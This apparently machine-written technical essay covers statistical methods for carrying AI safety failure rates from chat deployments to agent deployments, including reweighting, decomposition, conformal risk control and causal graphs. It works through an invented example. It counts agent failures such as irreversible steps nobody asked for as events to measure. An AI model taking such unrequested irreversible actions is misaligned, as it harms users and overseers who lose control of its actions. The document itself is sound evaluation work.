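# Carrying AI safety evidence from chat use to agent use: reweighting, causal transportability and Bayesian borrowing

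## The inference from one deployment setting to another

People can use the same language model for chat or as an agent. In chat use, a person sends messages and the model answers in text, which the person may or may not act on. In agent use, the model pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools, for instance by running code, editing files or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, similarly defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions.

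Developers usually have much more evidence about chat use than about agent use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave after release. They analysed about 1.3 million chat conversations and about 120,000 agent trajectories (the full runs of steps that an agent takes). The trajectories all came from OpenAI's own staff. A developer about to release an agent would like to use the larger body of chat evidence. Whether it can is a statistical question, which doctors have long faced when applying the results of a trial at one hospital to patients at another.

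The source setting is the deployment that produced the evidence, here usually chat use, and the target setting is the deployment that a safety claim is about, usually agent use. The quantity to carry from source to target is the failure rate, the share of tasks in which a defined unwanted event occurs. We state it per 100,000 tasks.

The event needs a definition that makes sense in both settings. A chat model without tools cannot delete a database, but it can write the command, and a person then decides whether to run it. An analyst might define the event as "an irreversible step that nobody asked for", which the model proposes in chat and carries out as an agent. That definition treats a proposal and an action as the same failure, although the harm is very different.

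### Rates per turn and rates per task

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of exposure, which can be measured in turns (single replies by the model), conversations, tool calls or whole tasks. Chat and agent records tend to use different units, so the denominator causes more trouble than the event being counted.

The choice of unit can change a rate severalfold. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the estimates were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The user rate is seven times the message rate in the first case and five times in the second, so no single constant converts one unit into the other. These rates describe what users write rather than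 model failures, but the same arithmetic applies. The post also gives figures for suicidal intent, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, but the message figure includes implicit indicators and the user figure only explicit ones, so the gap reflects a change of definition as well as a change of unit.

Converting a rate per step into a rate per task takes two further numbers. Let $q$ be the failure rate per step, $m$ the average number of steps in a task, and $c$ the average number of failing steps in a task that has at least one. Then $N$ tasks contain $Nm$ steps, of which $qNm$ fail. Each failing task holds $c$ of these on average, so there are $qNm/c$ failing tasks, and

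$$\text{rate per task} = \frac{q\,m}{c}.$$

At 10 failing steps per 100,000 and 200 steps per task, the task failure rate is 2,000 per 100,000, or 2%, if failing steps never share a task ($c = 1$). If a model that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong, and a failing task contains 20 failing steps, the rate is 100 per 100,000, or 0.1%. Only an audit of whole trajectories can show which rate is right. Multiplying a per-turn chat rate by the length of an agent task gives at best an upper limit on the task failure rate, and even that assumes each agent step is as risky as a chat turn.

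Williams and colleagues use language models to grade only the last assistant turn of each conversation, so their chat rates are rates per turn. Their forecasts and outcomes are comparable because both use the same grader and the same unit. They also note that a typical agent trajectory can involve hundreds of tool calls, so a reader who compared one of their chat rates directly with a per-task agent rate could be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

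Rates from agent records are also hard to interpret because it is unclear what to divide by. Anthropic samples individual tool calls from its public API, which customers use to build their own products on Claude, and can't reliably group the calls into sessions. Workflows with many calls therefore count for more than workflows with few. In that sample, 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. If every task took 100 calls, that would average 0.8 irreversible calls per task. The same average would result if 80% of tasks contained one such call or if 1% of tasks contained 80. Turns also vary widely in length when agents use tools. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes when that figure peaked in early January 2026.

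Chat and agent use can both be measured in tasks. A task is a request that the model pursues until it is finished or dropped, whether that takes one reply or three hundred tool calls. A task with five failures counts once. Using this unit means someone also has to audit the chat record by whole exchanges.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has audited a million chat tasks, sorted them into three kinds, and counted the tasks in which one defined type of failure occurred. The developer also knows, from early users or the product plan, what mix of tasks the agent version will receive.

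| Kind of task | Chat tasks | Failures in chat | Chat failures per 100,000 | Share of chat tasks | Share of agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and writing | 800,000 | 40 | 5 | 80% | 10% |
| Coding | 180,000 | 18 | 10 | 18% | 60% |
| Credentials or irreversible changes | 20,000 | 40 | 200 | 2% | 30% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 98 | 9.8 | 100% | 100% |

The headline failure rate of 9.8 per 100,000 is correct for chat, but it would be a poor forecast for the agent even if the model behaved in exactly the same way there, because the mix of tasks differs. Tasks that involve credentials or irreversible changes fail forty times as often as advice and writing tasks, and they make up 2% of chat tasks but will make up 30% of the agent's.

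### Splitting the difference between two settings

Write $p_S(k)$ and $p_T(k)$ for the share of tasks of kind $k$ in the source and target settings, and $r_S(k)$ and $r_T(k)$ for the failure rates of that kind. The overall rates are weighted averages, $R_S = \sum_k p_S(k)\,r_S(k)$ and $R_T = \sum_k p_T(k)\,r_T(k)$. Now add and subtract a mixed quantity, $\sum_k p_T(k)\,r_S(k)$, which is the rate that would result if the target's tasks failed at the source's rates. Collecting terms gives

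$$R_T - R_S = \underbrace{\sum_k \big(p_T(k) - p_S(k)\big)\, r_S(k)}_{\text{task mix}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k p_T(k)\,\big(r_T(k) - r_S(k)\big)}_{\text{conditional shift}}.$$

This is an identity, so it holds for any two settings as long as all the rates in it exist. The task-mix part comes from differences in the assortment of tasks, and the conditional part comes from tasks of the same kind failing at different rates.

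Demographers have used the idea since 1955, when Evelyn Kitagawa asked how much of the gap between two groups' death rates comes from one group being older and how much from people of the same age dying at different rates. *The groupwise decomposition* (Paglino, 2026) begins its history of such methods with her work.

In the invented example, the table contains everything needed to calculate the task-mix part. Advice and writing contributes (0.10 − 0.80) × 5 = −3.5, coding contributes (0.60 − 0.18) × 10 = 4.2, and credential tasks contribute (0.30 − 0.02) × 200 = 56. The sum is 56.7 per 100,000. An agent that failed as often as chat on each kind of task would therefore have an overall rate of 66.5 per 100,000, nearly seven times the chat figure.

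The conditional part cannot be calculated from chat data alone, however much there is, because every term in it contains $r_T(k)$, the agent's failure rate on tasks of kind $k$. If the ability to act doubled the failure rate on credential tasks from 200 to 400 and left the rates on the other two kinds unchanged, the conditional part would be 0.30 × 200 = 60, and the agent's true rate would be 126.5.

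The split is not unique, and the choice of weights affects how alarming a given shift looks. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, describe Kitagawa's own version, which weights both parts by the average of the two groups. For the doubled credential rate, that version would assign 84.7 to task mix and 32 to conditional shift. Kitagawa's three-component variant, which separates out the interaction between the two changes, would assign 56.7 to task mix, 4 to the rate change (the doubling, weighted by the 2% share of credential tasks in chat) and 56 to the interaction. All three versions add up to the same 116.7. For a safety claim about agents, it is convenient to use source rates in the task-mix part and target shares in the conditional part, because this puts everything that chat data can supply in one part. This form also weights a change in behaviour by how often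 agents will meet the tasks concerned, whereas chat weights would have made the doubling look trivial.

### Overlap and shared mechanisms

Two assumptions would let the chat record do the whole job, and both can be read off the identity.

The task-mix part contains $r_S(k)$ for every kind of task. If some kind occurs in the target setting but never in the source, its $r_S(k)$ is undefined and the sum cannot be computed. The overlap condition rules this out by requiring $p_S(k) > 0$ wherever $p_T(k) > 0$. If the chat product had refused all tasks involving credentials, the record would have contained no counterpart to the 30% of agent tasks that involve them, and even a million audited tasks would have provided no evidence about that 30%.

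In practice, overlap is a matter of degree. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) apply the same kind of split to the errors of prediction models. One such model, which predicts employment, is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, but 61% accurate in Maryland. The paper's central point is that one can compare failure rates for like cases only where both populations have such cases. Cai and colleagues therefore measure conditional shift on a shared distribution that weights each kind of case in proportion to $p_S\,p_T/(p_S + p_T)$, which is large only where both shares are large. In the invented example, this puts about 56% of the weight on coding, 36% on advice and writing and 8% on credential tasks. A comparison averaged over the shared distribution would mostly describe coding, even though credential tasks account for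 60 of the 66.5 failures expected per 100,000 agent tasks.

Cai and colleagues suggest different remedies depending on what causes the drop. If the target has more of the hard cases that the source also contained, reweighting the old data may be enough. If the drop comes from cases that the source rarely or never contained, someone has to collect those cases. If similar cases behave differently in the two settings, the options are new data from the target or better covariates (the recorded features of a task, such as its topic, its length or the permissions involved).

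That last case violates the other assumption, that the two settings share a mechanism. They do if $r_T(k) = r_S(k)$ for every kind of task in the target, which makes the conditional part zero, so only the mix of tasks differs. Statisticians call this covariate shift, a term that *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) traces to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

Whether the assumption holds depends on which covariates the developer recorded. Suppose the 180,000 coding tasks in the example were half short ones, with 3 failures, and half long ones, with 15. If 90% of the agent's coding tasks are long, its coding failure rate will be about 15 per 100,000 instead of 10, even though the rate for each length of task is unchanged. A developer who recorded length could attribute the increase to a change in task mix. Without that record, the increase would appear as a conditional shift,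 and the developer might conclude that tools had changed the model's behaviour. Recording more covariates can therefore reclassify some conditional shift as a change in task mix, but it cannot remove a change that comes from the model acting differently when it has tools.

The record of the shared-mechanism assumption elsewhere is not encouraging. Jin and colleagues tested it on two large projects in which laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments, 680 studies at 65 sites in all. Prediction intervals that allowed only for differences in participants' recorded characteristics missed the results at new sites too often, even though the sites tried to follow one protocol. More hopefully, they also found that the conditional shift was often no larger than the covariate shift once both were on a suitable scale, so the covariate shift gave some idea of the size of the hidden conditional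 shift. But they limit this finding to differences that build up from many small accidents. Giving a model tools is one large, deliberate change, and it seems unwise to count on the same pattern there. Similarly, Williams and colleagues do not offer their own forecasts as evidence of robustness to a step-change in what a model can do.

### When the record contains no failures

The failures that worry people most may not appear in the record at all, but a count of zero still gives an upper bound on their probability. If each of $n$ independent tasks fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper bound of roughly $-\ln(0.05)/n$, which is very nearly $3/n$ and is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended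 the rule (for $n$ above 30) to fellow surgeons who were claiming zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations.

By the rule of three, a team that runs 3,000 agent tasks without a failure can claim a failure rate below 100 per 100,000. An agent with a true failure rate of 66.5 per 100,000 would still pass that test without a failure about one time in seven. Lowering the bound to the chat product's 9.8 per 100,000 would take about 30,600 tasks without a failure. Independence also matters, because a thousand runs of the same ten prompts provide much less evidence than a thousand different tasks.

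The chat record gives a much tighter bound, but only for the chat mix of tasks. If some graver failure never occurred in the million chat tasks, the bound is 0.3 per 100,000. If that failure is possible only in credential tasks, the relevant $n$ is 20,000 and the bound for those tasks is 15 per 100,000. If 30% of agent tasks are of this kind, the bound for the agent is 4.5 per 100,000, fifteen times the bound from the whole chat record. This still assumes that the same mechanism produces the failure in both settings.

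Even large records can miss very rare events. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the forecasting study, puts the method's lower limit at about one event in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

### Three ways to use the chat record

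Importance weighting weights each chat task by how common its kind is among agent tasks. This gives the 66.5 in the example and treats the conditional part as zero. Causal transportability uses a graph of the process that produces failures, marked where chat and agent use may differ, to determine which chat results carry over and which quantities need new measurements. Bayesian borrowing uses the chat rates as a discounted first estimate of the agent rates, then updates that estimate with direct agent tests.

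## Reweighting chat records to match agent tasks

Importance weighting changes how much each task in the chat record counts. Kinds of task that are more common in agent use than in chat get a weight above one, and less common kinds get a weight below one. Pollsters do the same when a sample contains too few young people. The method requires a description of the tasks agents will receive and a chat record with failures marked. It doesn't require data on agent failures, so a developer can apply it before release, but it gives the right answer only if the same mechanism produces failures in both settings.

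### From covariates to weights

The analyst first chooses covariates that both settings record. Their values should not depend on what the model does. The topic of a request and the permissions that come with it are suitable in this respect, but the number of tool calls is not, because a model that has gone wrong may make more of them. A covariate is worth including if it predicts failure and its distribution differs between the settings. For example, if agents received far more requests in English than chat does, but failures were equally common in every language, weighting by language would add noise without removing bias.

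Write $x$ for the covariates of a task. The importance weight is the density ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}.$$

When the covariates sort tasks into a few kinds, or strata, the ratio can be found by counting: each stratum's weight is its share of agent tasks divided by its share of chat tasks. In the invented example, credential tasks make up 30% of agent tasks and 2% of chat tasks, so their weight is 15. Coding tasks get a weight of 60/18 = 3.33, and advice and writing tasks get 10/80 = 0.125. The weights are all finite only if the overlap condition holds. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) makes the same assumption for importance sampling in general.

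Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, count strata this way for question-answering systems and require the analyst to fix the strata before seeing the data. Finer strata make the shared-mechanism assumption more believable but leave fewer tasks in each stratum. In their analysis, the amount of data sufficient to estimate the weights grows in proportion to the number of strata and to the square of the largest weight allowed.

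Counting breaks down with free text or dozens of covariates, because almost every task then forms a stratum of its own. An analyst could estimate the two densities separately and divide one by the other, but *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift* warns that this tends to work badly, since estimating a density is itself hard. A classifier avoids the problem. The analyst pools $n_S$ chat tasks with $n_T$ agent tasks and trains the classifier to predict which setting each task came from. If $c(x)$ is the predicted probability that a task came from agent use, Bayes' rule gives

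$$w(x) = \frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)} \cdot \frac{n_S}{n_T}.$$

If the pool holds the million chat tasks and 10,000 agent tasks, it contains 20,000 credential tasks from chat and 3,000 from agents. The odds that a credential task came from an agent are then 0.15. Multiplying by 100, the ratio of chat tasks to agent tasks in the pool, gives the weight of 15 again. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) notes that any classifier that outputs probabilities works, and that the target tasks need no outcome labels, so nobody has to grade the 10,000 agent tasks.

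The classifier's probabilities must be accurate. If it reports odds of 0.12 for credential tasks instead of 0.15, those tasks get a weight of 12, and the estimate is 12 per 100,000 too low if the other weights are unchanged. A classifier that separates the settings perfectly also can't be used for reweighting, because its weights are all zero or infinite.

### The weighted failure rate

Let $Y_i$ be 1 if chat task $i$ failed and 0 otherwise. The weighted estimate of the agent's failure rate is

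$$\hat R_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,Y_i.$$

Analysts often divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, so that multiplying every weight by a constant does not change the result. Both versions converge to the failure rate the agent's tasks would have if each kind of task failed as often as it does in chat. This is because, averaged over the chat distribution, each kind of task contributes $p_S(x)\,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,r_S(x) = p_T(x)\,r_S(x)$.

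In the example, the 40 failures in advice and writing count as 5, the 18 in coding count as 60, and the 40 in credential tasks count as 600. The total is 665 per million tasks, or 66.5 per 100,000, the same as before.

The use of these weights for covariate shift goes back to Shimodaira's 2000 paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. To fit a model, Shimodaira multiplied each observation's log-likelihood by the density ratio. This helps when the model is misspecified, meaning too simple to describe the truth. Ordinary fitting already converges on the right answer if the model is correctly specified. The raw chat rate can be seen as the fit of a badly misspecified model, in which every task has the same probability of failure. Maximising the weighted likelihood of that one-parameter model gives $\sum w_i Y_i / \sum w_i$, which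 is 66.5 per 100,000.

### How much evidence remains

Weighting costs precision, because the estimate now depends mostly on a small part of the record. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) defines as the number of direct samples from the target that would perform as well as the weighted sample. If every outcome had the same variance $\sigma^2$, the weighted average would have variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$. A direct sample of size $n_{\text{eff}}$ would have variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

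$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the formula more carefully with the delta method, a linear approximation to the variance of a ratio. In the example, the weights sum to 1,000,000 and their squares sum to 6,512,500, so the effective sample size is about 153,550, which is about 85% smaller than the full record.

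Even that figure is too optimistic here. A direct sample of 153,550 agent tasks would estimate a rate of 66.5 with a standard error of about 6.6 per 100,000. The correct standard error adds up the uncertainty from each stratum:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_k p_T(k)^2\,\frac{r_S(k)\,\big(1-r_S(k)\big)}{n_k}} \approx 9.6 \text{ per } 100{,}000,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of chat tasks of kind $k$. The formula for the effective sample size assumes equal variances, but an outcome that fails 200 times per 100,000 varies about forty times as much as one that fails 5 times. The 20,000 credential tasks combine the largest weight with the highest failure rate, and they account for about 98% of the variance. With a standard error of 9.6, the million chats are worth about 72,000 direct agent tasks, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 48 to 85 per 100,000.

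*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* points out that the same weighted sample can work well for estimating one quantity and be useless for another. Liu and colleagues found an example in simulations of systems that may decline to answer. In one family of simulations, the amount of data needed had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the average squared weight among accepted queries, but only 0.03 with the overall effective sample size.

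The same calculation shows where human graders should spend their time. Suppose they can sort tasks by kind cheaply, and then grade every credential chat but only a tenth of the others. They would grade 118,000 chats instead of a million, and the standard error would rise only from 9.6 to about 10.5. Each graded task then needs a second factor in its weight, one over its probability of being graded. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, prove that the combined formula recovers the target rate:

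$$R_T = \mathbb{E}_S\!\left[\frac{p_T(X)}{p_S(X)}\cdot\frac{D}{\pi(X)}\cdot Y\right],$$

where $D$ is 1 for a graded record and $\pi(X)$ is the probability of grading a record with covariates $X$. Developers who grade mainly the conversations that an automatic filter has flagged need this correction too. It works if the decision to grade depends only on recorded covariates and every kind of task has some chance of being graded. Ulichney and Coston stress that neither the first of these conditions nor covariate shift itself can be tested directly on the available data. In experiments with hospital records, their estimator, which also models the losses, followed the true target error more closely than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems.

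The agent's task mix is usually an estimate as well. If the 10%, 60% and 30% came from only 100 early agent tasks, uncertainty in the mix would add a standard error of about 8.7 per 100,000, bringing the total standard error to about 13. With 1,000 early tasks, the total would be about 10. Sorting more of these tasks is an easy way to improve the estimate because they don't need grading.

### Clipping large weights

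A classifier may give a few odd chats enormous weights. One failure with a weight of 5,000 would add 500 per 100,000 to the example's estimate. *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (2023) shows similar instability in simulations with exact weights. As the shift grew, only the weighted methods still gave cautious enough results, but those results varied widely from sample to sample.

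Analysts therefore often clip the weights, replacing every weight above a cap with the cap itself. This reduces the variance and introduces a bias.

| Cap | Weight on credential tasks | Estimate per 100,000 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 66.5 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 46.5 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 26.5 | 3.5 |

With a cap of 5, the estimate looks much more precise, but its 95% interval of about 20 to 33 is far below 66.5. Dividing by the sum of the clipped weights raises the estimate only to 33. Failures cannot be negative, so when the analyst divides by $n$, clipping can lower the estimate but never raise it, and understating failures is the wrong direction to err in for a safety claim.

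An analyst who clips the weights can at least report how much of the target the cap removes. At a cap of 5, the clipped weights represent only 80% of the agent's tasks, and the missing 20% all involve credentials. Clipping is easier to defend when a poor classifier has produced a few outliers than when agents really will meet a whole stratum fifteen times as often as in chat.

### Adding a model of failures

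The doubly robust estimator combines the weights with a model $g(x)$ that predicts the failure rate from the covariates. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1990s for data with missing values. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, apply it to language models. For failure rates it takes the form

$$\hat R_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g(x_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat w(x_i)\,\big(Y_i - g(x_i)\big).$$

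The first sum runs over $m$ ungraded agent tasks and averages the predicted failure rates. The other runs over the graded chat tasks and uses the weights to correct the predictions by how far they missed. (The derivation in the paper's appendix prints this correction with its sign reversed, which would double an error in $g$ instead of removing it.)

The estimator survives one wrong model because its bias is a product of two errors. Under covariate shift,

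$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}_S\big[(\hat w(X) - w(X))\,(r(X) - g(X))\big],$$

where $r(X)$ is the true failure rate. If the weights are right, the first bracket is zero everywhere and errors in $g$ do no harm. If the failure model is right, the other bracket is zero and errors in the weights do no harm.

Suppose the failure model in the example predicts 100 failures per 100,000 credential tasks instead of the correct 200. Its predictions alone would give an agent failure rate of 36.5 per 100,000. With correct weights, the correction adds 15 × 0.02 × 100 = 30 and restores the rate to 66.5. If the credential weight is also wrong, say 12 instead of 15, the estimate is 60.5, which is 6 too low. The faulty weights alone would give 54.5, which is 12 too low.

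With three strata and observed stratum rates, this method adds nothing to simple weighting. It helps when there are many covariates and both models are approximate. But if a covariate is missing from the record, both models are wrong, so having two gives no protection.

### Setting a threshold from weighted records

A developer can also use weighted records to set a safety control, such as a threshold on a risk score above which an agent must ask for approval. *Conformal Risk Control* gives a rule for this. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be 1 if past case $i$ was harmful and would have gone ahead at threshold $\lambda$. The rule picks the most permissive threshold at which

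$$\frac{\sum_i L_i(\lambda) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate. The added 1 treats the next, unseen case as a failure. If that case is exchangeable with the past ones, as if someone had drawn them all from the same pool in random order, the expected rate of harm is at most $\alpha$.

Under covariate shift, each past case counts by its weight and the new case by its own weight:

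$$\frac{\sum_i w_i L_i(\lambda) + w_{\text{new}}}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\text{new}}} \le \alpha.$$

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also makes the weights proportional to the density ratio. If the example's agent never had to ask for approval, the left side for a new credential task would be 680/1,000,015, or 68 per 100,000. A developer with a limit of 50 per 100,000 would have to lower the threshold until enough risky actions required approval.

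*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets (the past cases used to choose the threshold), so a developer with an unlucky set may exceed the limit. The guarantee also requires the exact density ratio. *Conformal Risk Control* left estimated ratios to future work, and *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* still describes that case as open.

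*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) extends the method to cases where a stricter threshold does not always reduce the loss. Its guarantee allows the risk to exceed $\alpha$ by an amount that grows in proportion to the largest weight. With a largest weight of 15, a million records and 100 candidate thresholds, the main term in that amount is about 2,700 per 100,000, forty times the rate in the example. The paper also shows that the bias from estimated weights is at most the average absolute error in the weights times the largest possible loss. If the credential weight is 12 instead of 15, that bound is 6,000 per 100,000, while the actual bias is 12 per 100,000. The bound is so loose because it covers the case where every wrongly weighted task fails. Such guarantees are informative for failures that happen in a few per cent of cases, but much less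 so for rare ones.

Liu and colleagues show that having to estimate the weights can make certification much rarer. Their procedure either certifies that a system answers enough queries with few enough errors or declines to certify it. Across 1,024 simulated conditions, it certified 583 with the true weights and 8 with estimated weights, with no false certificates in either case. They also prove that if an analyst knows only an upper limit on the weights, no valid procedure can certify every system that meets the requirements, however large the sample. Fixing the strata in advance adds the structure that an upper limit lacks, provided that the weight is constant within each stratum.

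#### CORA: weighting by app

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) is a safety layer for agents that operate a mobile phone. It uses a model trained to give each proposed tap, swipe or text entry a risk score between 0 and 1. The agent carries out actions that score at or below a threshold set by conformal risk control. Actions that score higher go to another model, which recommends asking the user, reconsidering or stopping.

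People may use different apps in deployment from those in the calibration data, so Feng and colleagues weight each step by the app on screen. If app $a$ accounts for a share $s_a$ of calibration steps and $t_a$ of deployment steps, its weight is the ratio of the two, kept between a floor $w_{\min}$ and a cap $w_{\max}$:

$$w_a = \min\big\{w_{\max},\ \max\{w_{\min},\ t_a/s_a\}\big\}.$$

Both shares come from counting steps, and the deployment data need no labels. If a banking app accounted for 2% of calibration steps and 10% of deployment steps, each harmful calibration step in that app would get a weight of five, or the cap if that was lower. The threshold rule gives the unseen next step the largest allowed weight.

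Both populations consist of agent steps, so they differ much less than chat and agent use do. The weighting still assumes that steps in a given app are equally risky in both populations, even though people use the same app to check balances and to send money. Feng and colleagues call the weighting a conservative extension and claim that it restores the exact guarantee only if the assumptions of weighted conformal risk control hold. Using estimated ratios departs from those assumptions, and so does clipping ratios that hit a limit.

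Their experiments don't show whether the weights help. On 1,075 held-out examples with a limit of 5%, the agent carried out about 90% of proposed actions, and 2.4% of all proposed actions were both harmful and carried out. The ablation experiments test what the conformal threshold and three other components contribute by removing them, but none compares a weighted threshold with an unweighted one.

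CORA's headline figures also depend on the task mix. On a benchmark of 150 harmful tasks, 4.37% of steps were harmful and carried out. Feng and colleagues also report 2.19% for an equal mix of steps from harmful and benign tasks. If only 1% of steps came from harmful tasks, the same calculation would give about 0.04%. These rates are per step, so an agent right at a 1% limit would carry out an average of two harmful steps in a 200-step task.

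### Variables missing from the record

Analysts who weight free text usually first turn it into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that a model computes from the text. Lin and colleagues point out that weighting by embeddings can miss variables in two ways. The text may omit a variable, such as who wrote it or, for an agent, whether a password opens a test system or a live one. The embedding may also lose information that is in the text, because a fixed-length list of numbers cannot preserve everything in an arbitrarily long text. Two requests that differ in one crucial word can have nearly the same embedding and so get nearly the same weight.

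Suppose that one in twenty of the example's credential chats involved a live system, that all 40 credential failures occurred in those chats, and that nobody recorded which chats involved one. The failure rate for live systems would be 4,000 per 100,000. If one in ten of the agent's credential tasks involves a live system, its failure rate on credential tasks is 400 per 100,000 instead of 200, and its overall rate is 126.5 instead of 66.5. The model behaves identically in chat and agent use, but the result is the same as if the ability to act had doubled its failure rate on credential tasks.

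Lin and colleagues extend earlier work on omitted variables in causal inference to limit how large this error can be:

$$|\text{error}| \le \rho\; C_Y\; C_D\; \sigma\; \nu.$$

| Term | What it measures | Source | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma^2$ | Average squared error of the failure model on source tasks | Data | 0.000098 |
| $\nu^2$ | Average squared weight | Data | 6.51 |
| $C_Y^2$ | Share of $\sigma^2$ that the missing variables would explain | Assumption | 1.6% |
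| $C_D^2$ | Proportional increase in $\nu^2$ if the weights also used the missing variables | Assumption | 3.6% |
| $\rho$ | Correlation between the changes that the missing variables would make to the failure model and to the weights | Assumption | 1 |

The logic is the same as for the doubly robust estimator. A missing variable causes bias only if it would change both the predicted failure rates and the weights, and the bias is largest when it would raise both for the same tasks. $C_Y\sigma$ is the typical size of the change in the failure rates, and $C_D\nu$ is the typical size of the change in the weights. (Lin and colleagues define $\rho$ as a squared correlation and then square it again in the bound. The algebra calls for the plain correlation, and using the printed definition would make the bound too small.)

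An analyst can calculate $\sigma\nu$ from the chat record and the agent's task mix. In the example it is about 2,525 per 100,000. Multiplying it by the product of the three assumed terms, 0.0238, gives the error of 60. So a missing variable that explains under 2% of the leftover variation in outcomes can nearly double the failure rate. Almost all the variation in a rare event is unexplained to begin with, and an assumption that looks modest on this scale may be realistic or very pessimistic.

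Lin and colleagues suggest choosing the assumed values by benchmarking. The analyst removes some recorded covariates, measures how much the failure model and the weights change, and assumes that the missing variables are about as strong as the removed ones. This is a reasonable guide, but the missing variables may be stronger than the recorded ones. If some labelled target data exist, the analyst can instead increase the product $\rho C_Y C_D$ until the bound matches the observed result.

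They tried the latter approach on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with competition mathematics problems as the source and altered versions of them as the target. One set of alterations kept each problem's logic, while the other changed it. The doubly robust estimate was too optimistic for both sets, and the estimated strength of the missing variables was much greater for the set with changed logic, where the estimate was also more over-optimistic.

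Lin and colleagues also compared several ways of representing the problems when they estimated the weights. For the problems with altered logic, most of the older and simpler text models did not capture the change, so they gave an average squared weight close to 1, which normally indicates almost perfect overlap. GPT-4.1 did capture it, gave a much larger average squared weight, and seemed least affected by missing variables. Comparing chat and agent tasks by their embeddings could lead to the same mistake, because weights close to 1 may mean either that the tasks are alike or that the embeddings don't capture how they differ.

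Their other experiments used the bound to train models rather than evaluate them. With product reviews, they generated labels from ten known features and then hid some of those features at random, repeating this 100 times. The more the hidden features mattered, the more training against the worst case improved on doubly robust training. Results on the target were best when they assumed a product of about 0.8 for a dataset of emotional sentences and about 0.06 for hate speech on two social media sites. Assuming a larger product made the models worse. These values do not carry over to failure rates, but they differ by a factor of thirteen, which suggests that no default value would be safe. In the running example, even 0.06 would allow an error of about 150 per 100,000.

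The bound also assumes overlap in the missing variables, meaning that any value found in agent tasks also occurs in some chats. The presence of a live password meets this condition because some chat users mention one. If the chat product never had working tools, the ratio for that variable is infinite, and no choice of $\rho$, $C_Y$ and $C_D$ makes the bound cover it.

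## Causal diagrams that say when a result carries over

An analyst who reweights chat records has to know which covariates matter, and can't learn this from the records alone. In causal transportability, the analyst works it out from a graph of what causes failures.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Each variable gets its value from a mechanism, which is a function of the variable's direct causes and of background influences outside the graph. The graph shows which variables enter each function, but not what the function is. An arrow means only that one variable may directly affect another, so leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim than drawing one. For example, a graph with no arrow from the user to the harm assumes that the user affects the harm only through other variables in the graph.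 A dashed two-headed arrow between two variables means that they share an unrecorded cause.

Causal notation distinguishes observing a value from setting it. $P(y \mid x)$ is the share of cases with outcome $y$ among those where $X$ equals $x$. $P(y \mid do(x))$ is the share of all cases that would have outcome $y$ if someone set $X$ to $x$ in every case. The do-operator replaces the mechanism for $X$ with a constant and leaves every other mechanism unchanged, which removes all arrows into $X$ from the graph.

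The treatment with the lower recovery rate among patients who received it can still be the better one to give everyone. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic whose doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. With one choice of the example's free parameter, 37.5% of patients on treatment 1 recover and nobody on treatment 0 does. Yet 40% of all patients would recover if everyone took treatment 0, and only 30% if everyone took treatment 1. Treatment 0 looks useless because doctors reserve it for patients who would not recover on either. Similarly, if people give a model tools only for tasks they think are safe, the failure rate among those tasks could be lower than the rate if every task came with tools.

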